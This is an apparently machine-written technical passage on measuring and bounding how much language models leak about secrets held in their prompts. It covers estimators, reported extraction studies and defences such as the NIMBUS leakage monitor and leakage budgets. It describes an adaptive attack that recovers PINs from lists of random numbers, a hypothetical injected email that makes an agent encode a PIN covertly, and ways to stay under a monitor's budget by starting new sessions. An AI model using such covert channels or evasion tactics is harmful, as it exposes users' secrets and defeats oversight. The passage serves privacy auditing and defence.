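Poole and colleagues show that a critic is a decoder in another form. Any critic defines the probabilities

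q(s|x) = P(s) e^f(s,x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^f(s,x) over secrets drawn from the prior. Putting these into the decoder's bound cancels H(S) and leaves, in nats, the average of f over real pairs minus the average of ln Z(x). The logarithm makes the last term hard to estimate, so two popular methods replace it with something larger, which keeps the result a lower bound:

- MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which subtracts ln E′[e^f], where E′ is the average over mismatched pairs. This is at least the average of ln Z(x), because the logarithm is concave.
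- NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, subtracts E′[e^(f−1)]. This is large enough because ln z is never more than z/e.

Both equal the mutual information if the critic is perfect and the averages are exact. In practice, the averages come from samples, and a few rare pairs can dominate E′.

Suppose a model states its PIN, which leaks 13.29 bits. A PIN paired with a randomly chosen conversation has one chance in 10,000 of matching it. Let a MINE critic give a score of 20 to matching pairs and 0 to all others. With exact averages, the estimate is the correct 13.29 bits. But 99.7% of batches of 32 random pairs contain no match, and the estimate is then 20 nats, or 28.9 bits, more than twice the entropy of the PIN. Poole and colleagues point out that a sampled MINE estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound.

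NWJ is correct on average for the same model, but only because rare, extremely low estimates offset its usual overestimate. With an ideal critic, most batches of 32 give 14.7 bits, but about one in 300 contains an accidental match and gives −436 bits. According to *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021), the variance of both estimators grows exponentially with the mutual information.

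InfoNCE avoids these swings by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic scores the true secret and K − 1 wrong ones, called negatives, against the same transcript, and the estimate is the average of

log₂ [ e^f(s,x) / ((1/K) Σₖ e^f(sₖ,x)) ]

where the sum covers all K options, including the true secret. The numerator is one of the terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 16 negatives the ceiling is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, even if the model states the whole PIN. An estimate of 13.29 bits would need at least 10,000 options.

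InfoNCE also underestimates leaks that are below its ceiling. If a model states which of four equally likely project names it holds, it leaks 2 bits. With four options and a perfect critic, InfoNCE gives 1.32 bits on average, because a randomly drawn negative is often the same name as the correct option. With 64 options it gives 1.97. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum estimate for a 2-bit leak at 1.19 bits with four options and 1.93 with 64. This example exceeds both, so the paper's formula is too strict, but its claim that no finite number of options gives the full value is correct. The paper proposes a variant, InfoNCE-anchor, in which the critic must also identify when none of the options is correct. This fixes the scale of the critic's scores, so averaging their logarithms estimates mutual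 information directly. The resulting estimate has no ceiling of log₂ K, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

McAllester and Stratos tested the estimators on artificial data with known mutual information, using batches of 128. They also tested their own alternative, which estimates H(S) and H(S|X) by training a separate model for each and subtracts one cross-entropy from the other. Converted into bits, the results were:

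| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

These results are best cases, because the researchers tuned every method to get as close as possible to the known answer. The difference of cross-entropies did well even when its models assumed the wrong type of distribution. But it can be above or below the true value, because both cross-entropies can be too high. On real text, it gave 55 bits for translated pairs of English and German sentences, and −2.6 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, whose true value is zero.

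A critic adds little for a planted PIN, because H(S) is known and a decoder can output all the necessary probabilities. The resulting bound has no log₂ K ceiling and doesn't involve exponential averages.

### Picking the largest estimate

*Bits Leaked per Query* keeps the largest of its three estimates, which biases the result upward because the largest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error. The paper argues that the largest of three lower bounds is still a lower bound, but this holds only for the exact values, not for noisy estimates. Suppose a model leaks nothing and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. Each estimate averages zero, but the largest of the three averages 0.085 bits. The bias is smaller if the three estimates use the same data and their errors are positively correlated.

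Fairoze and colleagues report the best result over many prompts and decoders, which creates the same problem unless they chose the best prompt and decoder on separate data. An auditor should choose them on one set of conversations and compute the final figure on another.

### What a low estimate means

A decoder that beats guessing by more than sampling error shows that the model leaks, but a decoder that fails may just be a poor one. Fairoze and colleagues hid a single digit in the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave it requests that real users had sent to chatbots. A decoder that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, recovered the digit 12.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another decoder, which used statistics such as the length of the reply, recovered it 57.5% of the time, so an auditor who tried only the embeddings would have missed the leak.

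For the models that leaked least, Fairoze and colleagues found that the decoder did no better than chance however many training secrets they added. They concluded that the limit was the channel, not the amount of data. The result shows that more data of this kind does not help this decoder, but another decoder might find a signal in the same replies.

An adversary may also know something that no decoder can learn from examples. Suppose a malicious email persuades an agent to encrypt the PIN with the attacker's key and add the result to its replies as an order number. The order numbers look random to the auditor's decoder, so the estimated leakage is close to zero, even though the attacker can decrypt them and recover the PIN.

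To certify safety, an auditor would need a lower limit on the uncertainty that remains about the secret, which means showing that no predictor could do better than that limit. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower limit on entropy to a proof that superintelligence doesn't exist, and they aren't surprised that samples can't provide such a limit.

### A running total during the conversation

Estimates can still be useful as alarms. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes NIMBUS, a monitor for AI agents that hold passwords and other credentials. After each reply, a critic uses the conversation so far to compare the real credentials with 16 negatives, and NIMBUS adds the resulting InfoNCE score to a running total. When the total reaches 90% of a leakage budget, NIMBUS starts to remove suspicious parts of replies, and at 100% it blocks replies.

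The running total follows the chain rule. But each score estimates a lower bound, so a total below 10 bits doesn't show that the conversation has leaked less than 10 bits. Chauhan and Revankar call the total a practical signal and claim no formal guarantee. NIMBUS can score each reply at no more than 4.09 bits, so it needs at least three replies to reach the 10-bit budget, even if the first contains the entire password. Chauhan and Revankar leave sudden leaks to other parts of their system, which examine the model's internal activity and check the output for decoy credentials.

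The test of NIMBUS used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of a credential. With a budget of 10 bits, NIMBUS caught 90% of the attacks, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked nothing by mistake. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, and a search for the credential in the text caught none. With only 50 conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The conversations were also too short to show how the estimated total leakage behaves in long, harmless ones, where an upward error of 0.1 bits per turn would use up the budget in 100 turns.

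In the attacks that NIMBUS missed, the adversary extracted what it could early on, and the conversation ended before the total reached the budget. Starting a new conversation resets the total, so an adversary can stay under the budget indefinitely unless the company tracks leakage across sessions.

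## What has been measured in language models

In 2026, several research groups planted secrets in language models and tried to recover them from harmless replies. Most reported how often the adversary guessed correctly, and few reported the leakage in bits. If the secret has a known number of equally likely values, Fano's inequality converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits leaked.

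### Numbers of one to eight digits

Fairoze and colleagues ran the broadest test. In April 2026 they collected replies from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model had a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in its system prompt and an instruction to keep the number private.

The decoders recovered every one-digit number from six of the eight models. They recovered every two-digit number in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The best result for eight-digit numbers was 41% of the individual digits, from Gemini, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Leading digits leaked most, and the best decoder always identified the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit numbers.

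GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. The decoders identified a single digit 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano and 99% from Grok 4.1 Fast, but learned very little about two-digit numbers from either. The paper says the decoders did no better than chance on either model at four digits or more. This seems too strong for Grok 4.1 Fast, because the paper also reports that the first digit of an eight-digit number leaked more than 30% of the time from every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

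Requests for lists, grids and tables of random numbers leaked the most, while requests for recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. Fairoze and colleagues also tested a one-digit secret by giving six of the models 178 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and deleting every digit from the replies. A decoder that used only the meaning of the remaining text identified the secret digit 61% of the time for Opus, which implies a leak of at least 1.1 of the digit's 3.32 bits.

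The 82% result came from the adaptive attack, which needs one new reply per digit. The adversary asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, guesses the first digit of the secret from the reply, then asks for 100 numbers that start with that digit to guess the second, and so on. Training the decoders beforehand takes about 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 for Opus at August 2026 prices. But those queries go to the public model, so the company whose assistant holds the secret never sees them, and they don't count toward its query limit. The adversary can then use the same decoders against other companies that use the model.

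In a separate test, attackers who actively manipulated agents built on Opus and Gemini often recovered entire Social Security numbers.

### From accuracy to bits

The earlier minimum of 10.2 bits for Opus assumes that the 82% success rate holds for four-digit numbers in general. The main test set for each length had about 100 numbers, and if the 82% comes from a set of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. The minimum would then be 8.9 bits.

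Some of the published rates are for individual digits. Fano's inequality then applies to each digit, with ten candidates, and the sum of the results is a valid lower bound on the leak because the uncertainty about a number is never more than the sum of the uncertainties about its digits. Recovering 41% of the digits of an eight-digit number implies a leak of at least 3.8 of its 26.6 bits.

Fairoze and colleagues also report the cross-entropy of their decoders, which puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. For two-digit numbers, which have 6.64 bits of entropy, the two methods give very different minimums:

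| Model | Best accuracy | Lowest cross-entropy | Minimum leakage from cross-entropy | Minimum leakage from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% of numbers | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% of numbers | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% of digits | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits | 6.32 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% of digits | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits | 6.52 bits |
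| Grok 4 | 94.5% of digits | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits | 5.68 bits |

For Opus, a perfect score is compatible with a cross-entropy of 2.06 bits because a decoder can identify the right number while giving it a low probability, as in the earlier example.

The two figures may come from different prompts or decoders, because the paper reports the best value of each. No configuration had a cross-entropy below 2.06 bits, so the one that recovered every number assigned too little probability to its correct guesses. Adjusting its probabilities on a separate set of conversations would bring the two minimums closer together without changing any of its guesses.

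The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Even a perfect score on about 100 numbers is compatible with a true accuracy of 96%, which would imply 6.2 bits instead of 6.64.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the number it must protect. If a model writes 100 random two-digit numbers, never choosing the secret one and choosing the other 99 with equal probability, about 36 of those 99 will also be missing by chance. The adversary then has about 37 candidates out of 100 and has learned 1.4 bits. After 500 numbers, fewer than one other value is missing on average, so the secret is easy to spot.

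To check whether the leak came from protecting the number, the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the prompt. Their decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models, but never did better than chance on the other numbers. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than neighbouring numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

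They also varied the confidentiality instruction. The decoder, trained only on replies under the standard instruction, identified the following shares of the digits in two-digit numbers, where guessing gives 10%:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | "Keep it private" in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

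For Opus and GPT-5.4, a more forceful instruction made the number easier to recover. The figures in the last column may be low partly because the decoder wasn't trained on replies given under that column's instruction. Such a mismatch can't explain why accuracy rose under the formal policy, although the test used only ten secret numbers.

Across all eight models, those that suppressed the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This mostly reflects the gap between the leaky and the resistant models. Among the three leakiest models the correlation is 0.5, but three data points are too few for that to mean anything. Opus leaks more than GPT-5.4 although it suppresses the number less.

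Avoiding the exact number can't fully explain how longer secrets leak either. A list of 100 four-digit numbers rules out at most 100 of 10,000 candidates, so it leaks at most 0.0145 bits this way. Avoidance can explain the last steps of the adaptive attack, because once the adversary knows the first three digits, only ten numbers are left, and a list of 100 draws will show which one is missing. But to reveal the first digit, the model has to change something broader, such as how often its numbers start with that digit.

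Those last steps depend on getting the earlier digits right, so the 82% is a best case. With other numbers in the prompt and a less favourable set-up, the researchers recovered only 0.3% to 2.3% of four-digit numbers from Opus and Gemini. These rates are still at least 30 times better than chance, but a success rate of 1.4% implies a minimum leakage of only 0.08 bits.

Training affects leakage too. Fairoze and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The decoder's cross-entropy for two-digit numbers fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits after the final stage of reinforcement learning, so the minimum leakage rose from 3.7 to 5.3 bits. Newer models therefore have to be tested separately. The published figures are already becoming outdated, as xAI retired both Grok models in May 2026, a month after the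 researchers collected their data.

### A PIN recovered from lists of even numbers

Bhardwaj and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B's lists of random numbers using the model's own weights. They identified 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly, using about 20 lists of ten even numbers per PIN. By Fano's inequality, this 48% success rate means the lists leaked at least 5.4 bits about the PIN. With only 50 PINs, the true rate could be as low as 35%, which would lower the bound to 3.7 bits.

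Fano's inequality doesn't account for how highly the adversary ranked the true PIN when its top guess was wrong. The true PIN was among the top five candidates in 36 cases and among the top ten in 42. These ranks give another bound if the informant from the proof of Fano's inequality first tells the adversary whether the PIN ranks first, second to fifth, sixth to tenth or lower, and then which candidate in that group it is. The first message carries at most 1.8 bits and the second at most 2.9 on average, so at most 4.7 bits of uncertainty about the PIN remained and at least 8.6 bits had leaked.

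The filtering of the lists complicates these figures. To exclude simple copying, Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Because this filter depends on the PIN, the remaining lists can reveal something about the PIN even if the model's numbers had nothing to do with it. An adversary who knew the rule could eliminate every candidate PIN that would have caused one of those lists to be discarded. Each number eliminates about 54 candidates, and 20 lists contain 200 numbers, many of which eliminate the same candidates. For random even numbers, the filter could reveal at most about 1.6 bits.

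That is too little to explain a leak of at least 5.4 bits. The scoring method also makes no use of the rule, since it computes likelihoods as if no lists had been removed. The filter may even have made recovery harder, because the model copied the PIN into about 2% of its lists, far more often than chance, and the filter removed those lists. In an easier test, the adversary saw a single list and had to identify which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none. Accuracy was 77.2% before filtering and just over 73% after it.

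The filter could still have helped if the model tends to avoid numbers that resemble the PIN, because the remaining lists would look even more typical of the true PIN. One could check this by taking lists from a model that has no PIN, filtering them with a made-up one, and seeing whether the scoring method picks out the made-up PIN more often than chance.

The attack needed several lists. On the 12 PINs used to develop the method, the researchers recovered no PINs from one or three lists, three PINs from five lists, six from 20 lists and five from 30. The attack also needs replies that vary. When the researchers asked for integers from 1 to 10 instead, the model gave nearly the same list whatever the PIN, and accuracy in the five-way test fell to the 20% expected by chance. This fits the rule that leakage can't exceed the entropy of the replies.

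Stronger instructions lowered accuracy in this experiment. Accuracy in the five-way test was 79% under the usual instruction, 60% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and 44% when the prompt warned of an audit for leaks. Fairoze and colleagues found the opposite for Opus and GPT-5.4. The instructions may explain the difference, since Fairoze and colleagues' formal policy forbids revealing the number in any form, while the instructions given to Qwen concern the secret's influence on other answers. But the models and recovery methods also differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues had less success with two other open models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

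### Words, memories and personal data

*Can You Keep a Secret?* used 15 secret words, such as "violin", "entropy" and "invoice". A reader saw two stories written by a model and had to say which one belonged to a given word. The reader was usually the same model that had written the stories. Readers were right 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

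When the models were instructed to avoid every theme associated with the word, accuracy fell to 25% for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. Consistently wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are as useful as right ones if the adversary knows to reverse them. By Fano's inequality, the 79% accuracy on Llama 4's ordinary stories implies at least 0.26 bits about which story belongs to which word, while GPT-5.4's 8.8% implies at least 0.57. GPT-5.4 therefore leaked more when trying to hide the word than Llama 4 did in its ordinary stories. These rates are less certain than the 420 comparisons per model suggest, because the comparisons are all pairings of the same 15 words.

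Naming the word without a list of options is harder. With up to 20 guesses, the reader named it in 14 of 30 trials for Opus. Converting this into bits requires a prior over the words a user might choose. If the word came from a list of 10,000 equally likely words, the result would imply a leak of at least 3.2 bits. The instruction to avoid related themes did help here, cutting the number of words named from 45 to 2 in 210 trials across all seven models.

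Larger models leaked more in this study as well. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while readers of the 70-billion-parameter model's output were right 84% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models kept telling the same few. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

Fairoze and colleagues came closest to a test on private documents with an experiment on user memories, which are facts that an assistant stores about a person. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of memories and everyday tasks, such as writing an email, and tried to tell from its output whether a particular memory was in the prompt. Their trained decoder classified as present 64% of the memories that were in the prompt and 32% of those that were not. For a language model that searched the text for the memory, the rates were 8% and 2%. If each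 memory is equally likely to be present or absent, the decoder's rates correspond to a leak of 0.07 bits per memory and the language model's to 0.01 bits. The leak is small, and the test covered one fictional user, but a search of the text would have missed most of the leak.

None of these experiments measures how many bits a conversation reveals about a free-text secret, such as a confidential report. The tests with numbers used uniformly random secrets. To the adversary described earlier, who expects a birth year, a PIN has only 10.96 bits of entropy, so an 82% success rate would imply at least 7.9 bits of leakage instead of 10.2. It is unknown whether the attack would succeed as often on such PINs.

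Models also disclose some kinds of personal data more often than others. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested three models in 1,000 conversations. In each conversation, a user mentioned a personal detail and usually changed the subject before the model was asked for that detail. The models repeated email addresses in 57% to 81% of cases and phone numbers in 46% to 71%, but credit card and Social Security numbers in at most 6%. These rates count only outright disclosure, so they don't measure leakage through other text. A model that refuses to repeat a card number may still reveal part of the number by avoiding it.

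### Whether leakage builds up

In some tests of long conversations, most disclosure happened early. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 970 simulated tasks in which AI agents worked together for up to 20 turns. They recorded when a protected value, such as an account number, first appeared in the agents' messages, logs or other output. Of 311 first disclosures, 19 came in the first turn, 188 in the next two (94 per turn) and 104 in the remaining 17 (about 6 per turn).

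The script may have produced this pattern. Every turn after the first followed one of eight set types. Requests to confirm information led to a disclosure 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the other types, so disclosures would come early if those requests did.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether someone could infer protected values from text that did not disclose them, and found no such values in about 179,000 cases. They used a language model to search the text for clues. In the memory experiment, a language model used this way missed most of what a trained decoder found, so the result does not rule out statistical leakage.

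In a later study, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents discussed everyday matters such as a rental agreement, each with its own user's personal details. For almost every model, inappropriate disclosures peaked in the first or second of six turns. The effect of the later turns varied by model. Compared with single-turn conversations, six turns tripled the share of private details disclosed by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, from about 1.6% to 4.9%, but made almost no difference for one with 8 billion.

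These studies count details that appear in the text, and a detail can appear for the first time only once. Statistical evidence can accumulate for much longer, as long as each answer adds something new. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition with the roles reversed, so that the model's provider is the adversary. A small firm asks a cloud model about its prices and costs, but its software disguises the numbers before sending them. The provider sees all of the prompts and tries to work out the firm's profit margins.

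One disguise replaces the numbers in a prompt using a secret rule that preserves their order. When the rule changed with every query, the provider estimated a margin to within 5 percentage points in 25.0% of cases after one query and 59.4% after 16. Li and colleagues compared new rules with a reused one using a stronger attack that considers all the numbers in a prompt together. Over 16 queries, the attack's success rate rose by 30.0 percentage points when the rule changed each time and by 0.6 points when it stayed the same.

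Changing the key for every message is less safe here than reusing it, because each change gives the provider a new, independent view of the same numbers. A reused rule mostly repeats what the provider has already seen, as did the earlier survey that stored its altered answers. The study measures what the firm's prompts leak, not what a model's answers reveal. But a chatbot that samples each reply afresh is in much the same position as the firm that keeps changing its rule, which is how Bhardwaj and colleagues could recover PINs from 20 lists when one list was not enough.

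## Guaranteeing an upper limit on leakage

Neither tests like those in the previous sections nor output filters can prove that a model is safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read the PIN's digits from Qwen's internal activity the whole time the model was writing its lists of numbers. They conclude that filtering the text cannot guarantee confidentiality against an adversary who can compute the model's probabilities. Fairoze and colleagues likewise suggest that protecting a secret in the prompt may require information-theoretic guarantees on how the model generates text.

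A guaranteed upper limit on leakage has to hold for every query, including those nobody has tried, so the designer must constrain the table of answer probabilities. The designer can keep the secret out of the model's input, limit the number of possible transcripts, or limit how much the probabilities vary with the secret.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

If nothing in the model's input depends on the secret, the leakage is zero. It is often practical to keep the secret itself out of the input. For example, an assistant can check a customer's PIN without knowing it if a separate program compares the typed PIN with the stored one and reports only "match" or "no match". That report still depends on the PIN, so each guess at a random four-digit PIN leaks about 0.0015 bits, as on a login screen. Three different guesses find the PIN 0.03% of the time.

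*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) extends this separation to AI agents that work on private files. A cloud model plans the work using only an abstract description of the files, which gives details such as their types, relations and risk levels in a fixed vocabulary. A local program carries out the plan on the real files. In 60 test tasks, none of the sensitive items reached the cloud, and the full system lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness.

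The cloud model cannot learn more about the files than the descriptions and results it receives contain, but these can still reveal something. Yu and colleagues accept that a project's structure may reveal what kind of project it is. They also set a budget for how much the cloud may learn about each file over many turns, but they do not measure this budget in bits, so it does not directly limit mutual information.

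### Fixed menus and query caps

Suppose a system must use the secret, but can only give one of m fixed replies and answers at most T queries. Randomising does not help the adversary, so we can assume a deterministic strategy. Each query then follows from the earlier answers, and there are at most m^T different transcripts. Leakage cannot exceed the entropy of the transcript, so

I(S;X) ≤ H(X) ≤ T log₂ m

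This upper limit holds however the system chooses its replies. It applies to a model with memory, and even to one that an attacker has hijacked to signal the secret through which replies it gives.

A menu also limits the guessing probability directly, to at most m^T times the highest prior probability, because each transcript has only one best guess. For a random PIN:

| Possible replies | Queries allowed | Ceiling on leakage | Best guess is right at most |
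|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 bits | 0.64% |
| 10 | 2 | 6.64 bits | 1% |
| 2 | 14 | 13.29 bits (the whole PIN) | 100% |
| Any text of 100 tokens | 1 | 13.29 bits (the whole PIN) | 100% |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens could carry 1,661 bits, so limiting the length of free text does little to protect a PIN. Longer secrets are easier to protect. Fifty yes-or-no answers about a random 128-bit key leave the adversary at most one chance in 2⁷⁸ of guessing it.

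The chance of a correct guess also depends on the adversary's prior. The adversary who expects a birth year gives each of the hundred years a probability of 0.5%, so six yes-or-no answers could raise that chance to 32%.

The ceiling holds only if m counts everything the adversary can tell apart, including refusals, error messages and measurable delays. The query cap must also cover all queries about the secret, across every user and session. Otherwise an adversary with ten accounts gets ten times as many queries.

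### A budget for free text

For ordinary text, the limit has to apply to the probabilities. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when the adversary is the model's provider. The secret is a private document, which a small model on the user's device, the client, can read. A larger model in the cloud receives only a public view that the user has approved, such as the question without the document. The two models write the answer together.

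In such systems, the messages between the models can leak more than the answer does. In speculative decoding, a common method, the small model drafts a few tokens at a time and the large one accepts or rejects them. Suppose a user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The small model on the client drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it", and the large model in the cloud, which has not seen the bank statement, replaces this with "It depends on your balance." The answer reveals nothing about the balance, but the provider has already received it in the rejected draft.

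To test this, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. With speculative decoding, no answer contained the code, but in 5 of the 48 sessions where the researchers asked for it, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. They did not count drafts that contained only some of the digits.

Their alternative, ADLER, works as follows:

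1. The cloud model continues the answer and sends the client its most likely next tokens with their probabilities.
2. The client turns these into a public reference, a distribution over all tokens that does not depend on the private document.
3. The client tilts the reference towards tokens that the document supports, and draws the next token from the tilted distribution.
4. If the client's token differs from the cloud's, or after a fixed number of tokens, the client sends the answer so far and the cloud continues from there.

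The cloud therefore receives only the beginnings of the answer, never a draft or a rejected token. In the audit, no version of ADLER sent the code to the cloud outside the answer.

What remains is to limit the answer's own leakage. Write p(y) for the reference probability of token y. The tilted probability is

μ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(λ × score(y))

The score is high if the small model assigns the token a higher probability with the private document than without it. The weight λ ranges from 0, which leaves the reference unchanged, to 1. For each token, the client deducts the divergence D(μ‖p), in nats, from a leakage budget β, using the largest λ that the remaining budget allows. Once the budget runs out, λ is zero and the rest of the answer comes from the reference.

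For example, suppose the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 20% and the client raises it to 90%, scaling down all other tokens by the same factor. The charge is 0.9 ln (0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.8) = 1.15 nats. This charge is exact because the client knows both distributions. NIMBUS, the monitor described earlier, has to use estimates for the charges to its budget.

### Why the budget limits the leakage

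The proof compares the client's real answers with those of a client that never tilts, meaning λ is always zero. With the public view V and the cloud's random choices fixed, let P_s be the distribution of real answers when the private document is s, and let Q be the distribution of untilted answers, which is the same for every document. By the chain rule for divergence, D(P_s‖Q) is the average total charge over answers drawn from P_s. The client keeps the total at or below β for every answer, so D(P_s‖Q) ≤ β.

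The mutual information between the document and the answer is the average of D(P_s‖P̄) over documents, where P̄ is the distribution of answers averaged over all documents. Replacing P̄ with Q raises this average by D(P̄‖Q), which is never negative. The mutual information is therefore at most the average of D(P_s‖Q), which is at most β.

It remains to show that the messages add nothing to the answer. Each message is the beginning of the answer, and the cloud's own replies determine where it ends. The provider could therefore reconstruct every message from the public view, its own random choices and the finished answer. Yuan and colleagues write X for the private document and T for the transcript, so their result reads I(X;T|V) ≤ β. With S for the secret document and X for the transcript, as in earlier sections, it is

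I(S;X|V) ≤ β nats

The bound holds for any prior, even if the provider sends false probabilities, because the client tracks the leakage. It does not cover the timing of the messages or anything the public view reveals. Budgets for several answers add up, so the client has to keep a running total for each document.

The amount counted as leakage can be much higher than the actual leakage. If a client changes "It" to "Yes" regardless of what the bank statement contains, the change still counts as leakage, although the "Yes" reveals nothing about the balance.

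### What four nats allow

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a six-digit code and a budget of 4 nats. They show that the provider's chance r of guessing the code satisfies

r ln (r / 10⁻⁶) + (1 − r) ln [(1 − r) / (1 − 10⁻⁶)] ≤ 4

This is Fano's inequality in another form. The left side reaches 4 at r = 0.336, which agrees with the paper's figure of 0.34. A budget of 4 nats, 29% of the code's 13.8, therefore doesn't rule out a one-in-three chance of leaking the whole code, since a conversation could reveal either all of it or none.

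A menu with the same capacity gives much stronger protection. Four nats correspond to about 54 possible transcripts, which would limit the chance of guessing the code to 54 in a million. A mutual-information budget would have to be as small as 0.006 nats to limit that chance to one in 1,000, and the client could then make almost no use of the document.

In the audit, the answers contained the code 46 times out of 48 with no limit, and never with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The result for 16 nats is only an observation, because that budget is larger than the code's entropy and so guarantees nothing about the code.

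### The cost in accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also tested ADLER on 300 school mathematics problems, replacing every number with a placeholder in the cloud's view. The client's model had 0.5 billion parameters and the cloud's had 7 billion. With a scoring rule that accepts several answer formats, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model with placeholders only | 0.02 | none |
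| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 0.02 | 16 nats |
| Client model alone | 0.41 | none |
| Cloud writes a program, client runs it on the real numbers | 0.69 | none |
| ADLER, no limit | 0.83 | 72 nats |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 0.92 | not applicable |

Without a limit on leakage, ADLER doubles the client's accuracy. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stays near that of the cloud model working from placeholders, so the user would do better to run the small model alone. Step-by-step solutions use the private numbers repeatedly, and each use counts heavily against the limit. A limit of 64 nats recovers about two-thirds of the gain, but that allows 92 bits of leakage, far too many to protect a short secret.

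The program in the fourth row again shows how much a system can do without giving the model the secret. The cloud model writes code for the problem with placeholders, and the client runs it offline, sending nothing back. ADLER without a limit is 14 percentage points more accurate than the program, at an average charge of 72 nats per answer. But the program works only when the task is a calculation. On questions about documents, ADLER's answers were shorter and a typical one had a charge of 10 nats, but in the main tests ADLER was never significantly better than both the cloud model and the client model working alone.

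### Differential privacy

The ledger limits average divergence from a reference. Differential privacy is stricter and limits the ratio of probabilities for every possible answer. Statisticians usually apply it to databases, where adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result only slightly. For a secret in a prompt, the corresponding condition is

P(x|s) ≤ e^ε P(x|s′) for every answer x and every pair of secrets s and s′

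If ε is 0.1, no answer can be more than 10.5% likelier under one PIN than under another.

The limit on leakage follows in two steps. P(x) is an average of P(x|s′) over all secrets s′, so P(x|s) is at most e^ε P(x). The logarithm of P(x|s)/P(x) is therefore never more than ε, and mutual information is the average of that logarithm:

I(S;X) ≤ ε nats, or 1.44ε bits

The same ratio limits the guessing probability to e^ε times its prior value.

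For small ε, this bound on mutual information is too pessimistic, because it treats every answer as if it favoured the true secret as strongly as allowed. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if some answers are likelier under s than under s′, others must be less likely. The divergence between two such distributions is greatest when every ratio is either e^ε or e^(−ε), which gives

D = ε (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) ≤ ε²/2

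Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove a more general version of this inequality. The mutual information is at most the average divergence between pairs of secrets, because divergence is convex, so

I(S;X) ≤ ε²/2 nats

The second bound is tighter when ε is below 2. For the earlier yes-or-no reply that is wrong 40% of the time, the ratio of probabilities is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ε is 0.405. The first bound is then 0.585 bits and the second is 0.119 bits, while the true leakage is at most 0.029 bits.

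### Adding up over a conversation

If every answer satisfies the condition with the same ε, whatever came before it, the bounds add up even when the adversary adapts its queries. After T answers, the leakage is at most Tε nats and at most Tε²/2 nats. With ε = 0.1, a hundred answers leak at most 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) by the second bound, compared with 10 nats by the first. Bun and Steinke show how to convert the second bound into a limit on probabilities, which in this example keeps the chance of correctly guessing a random PIN below 0.8%.

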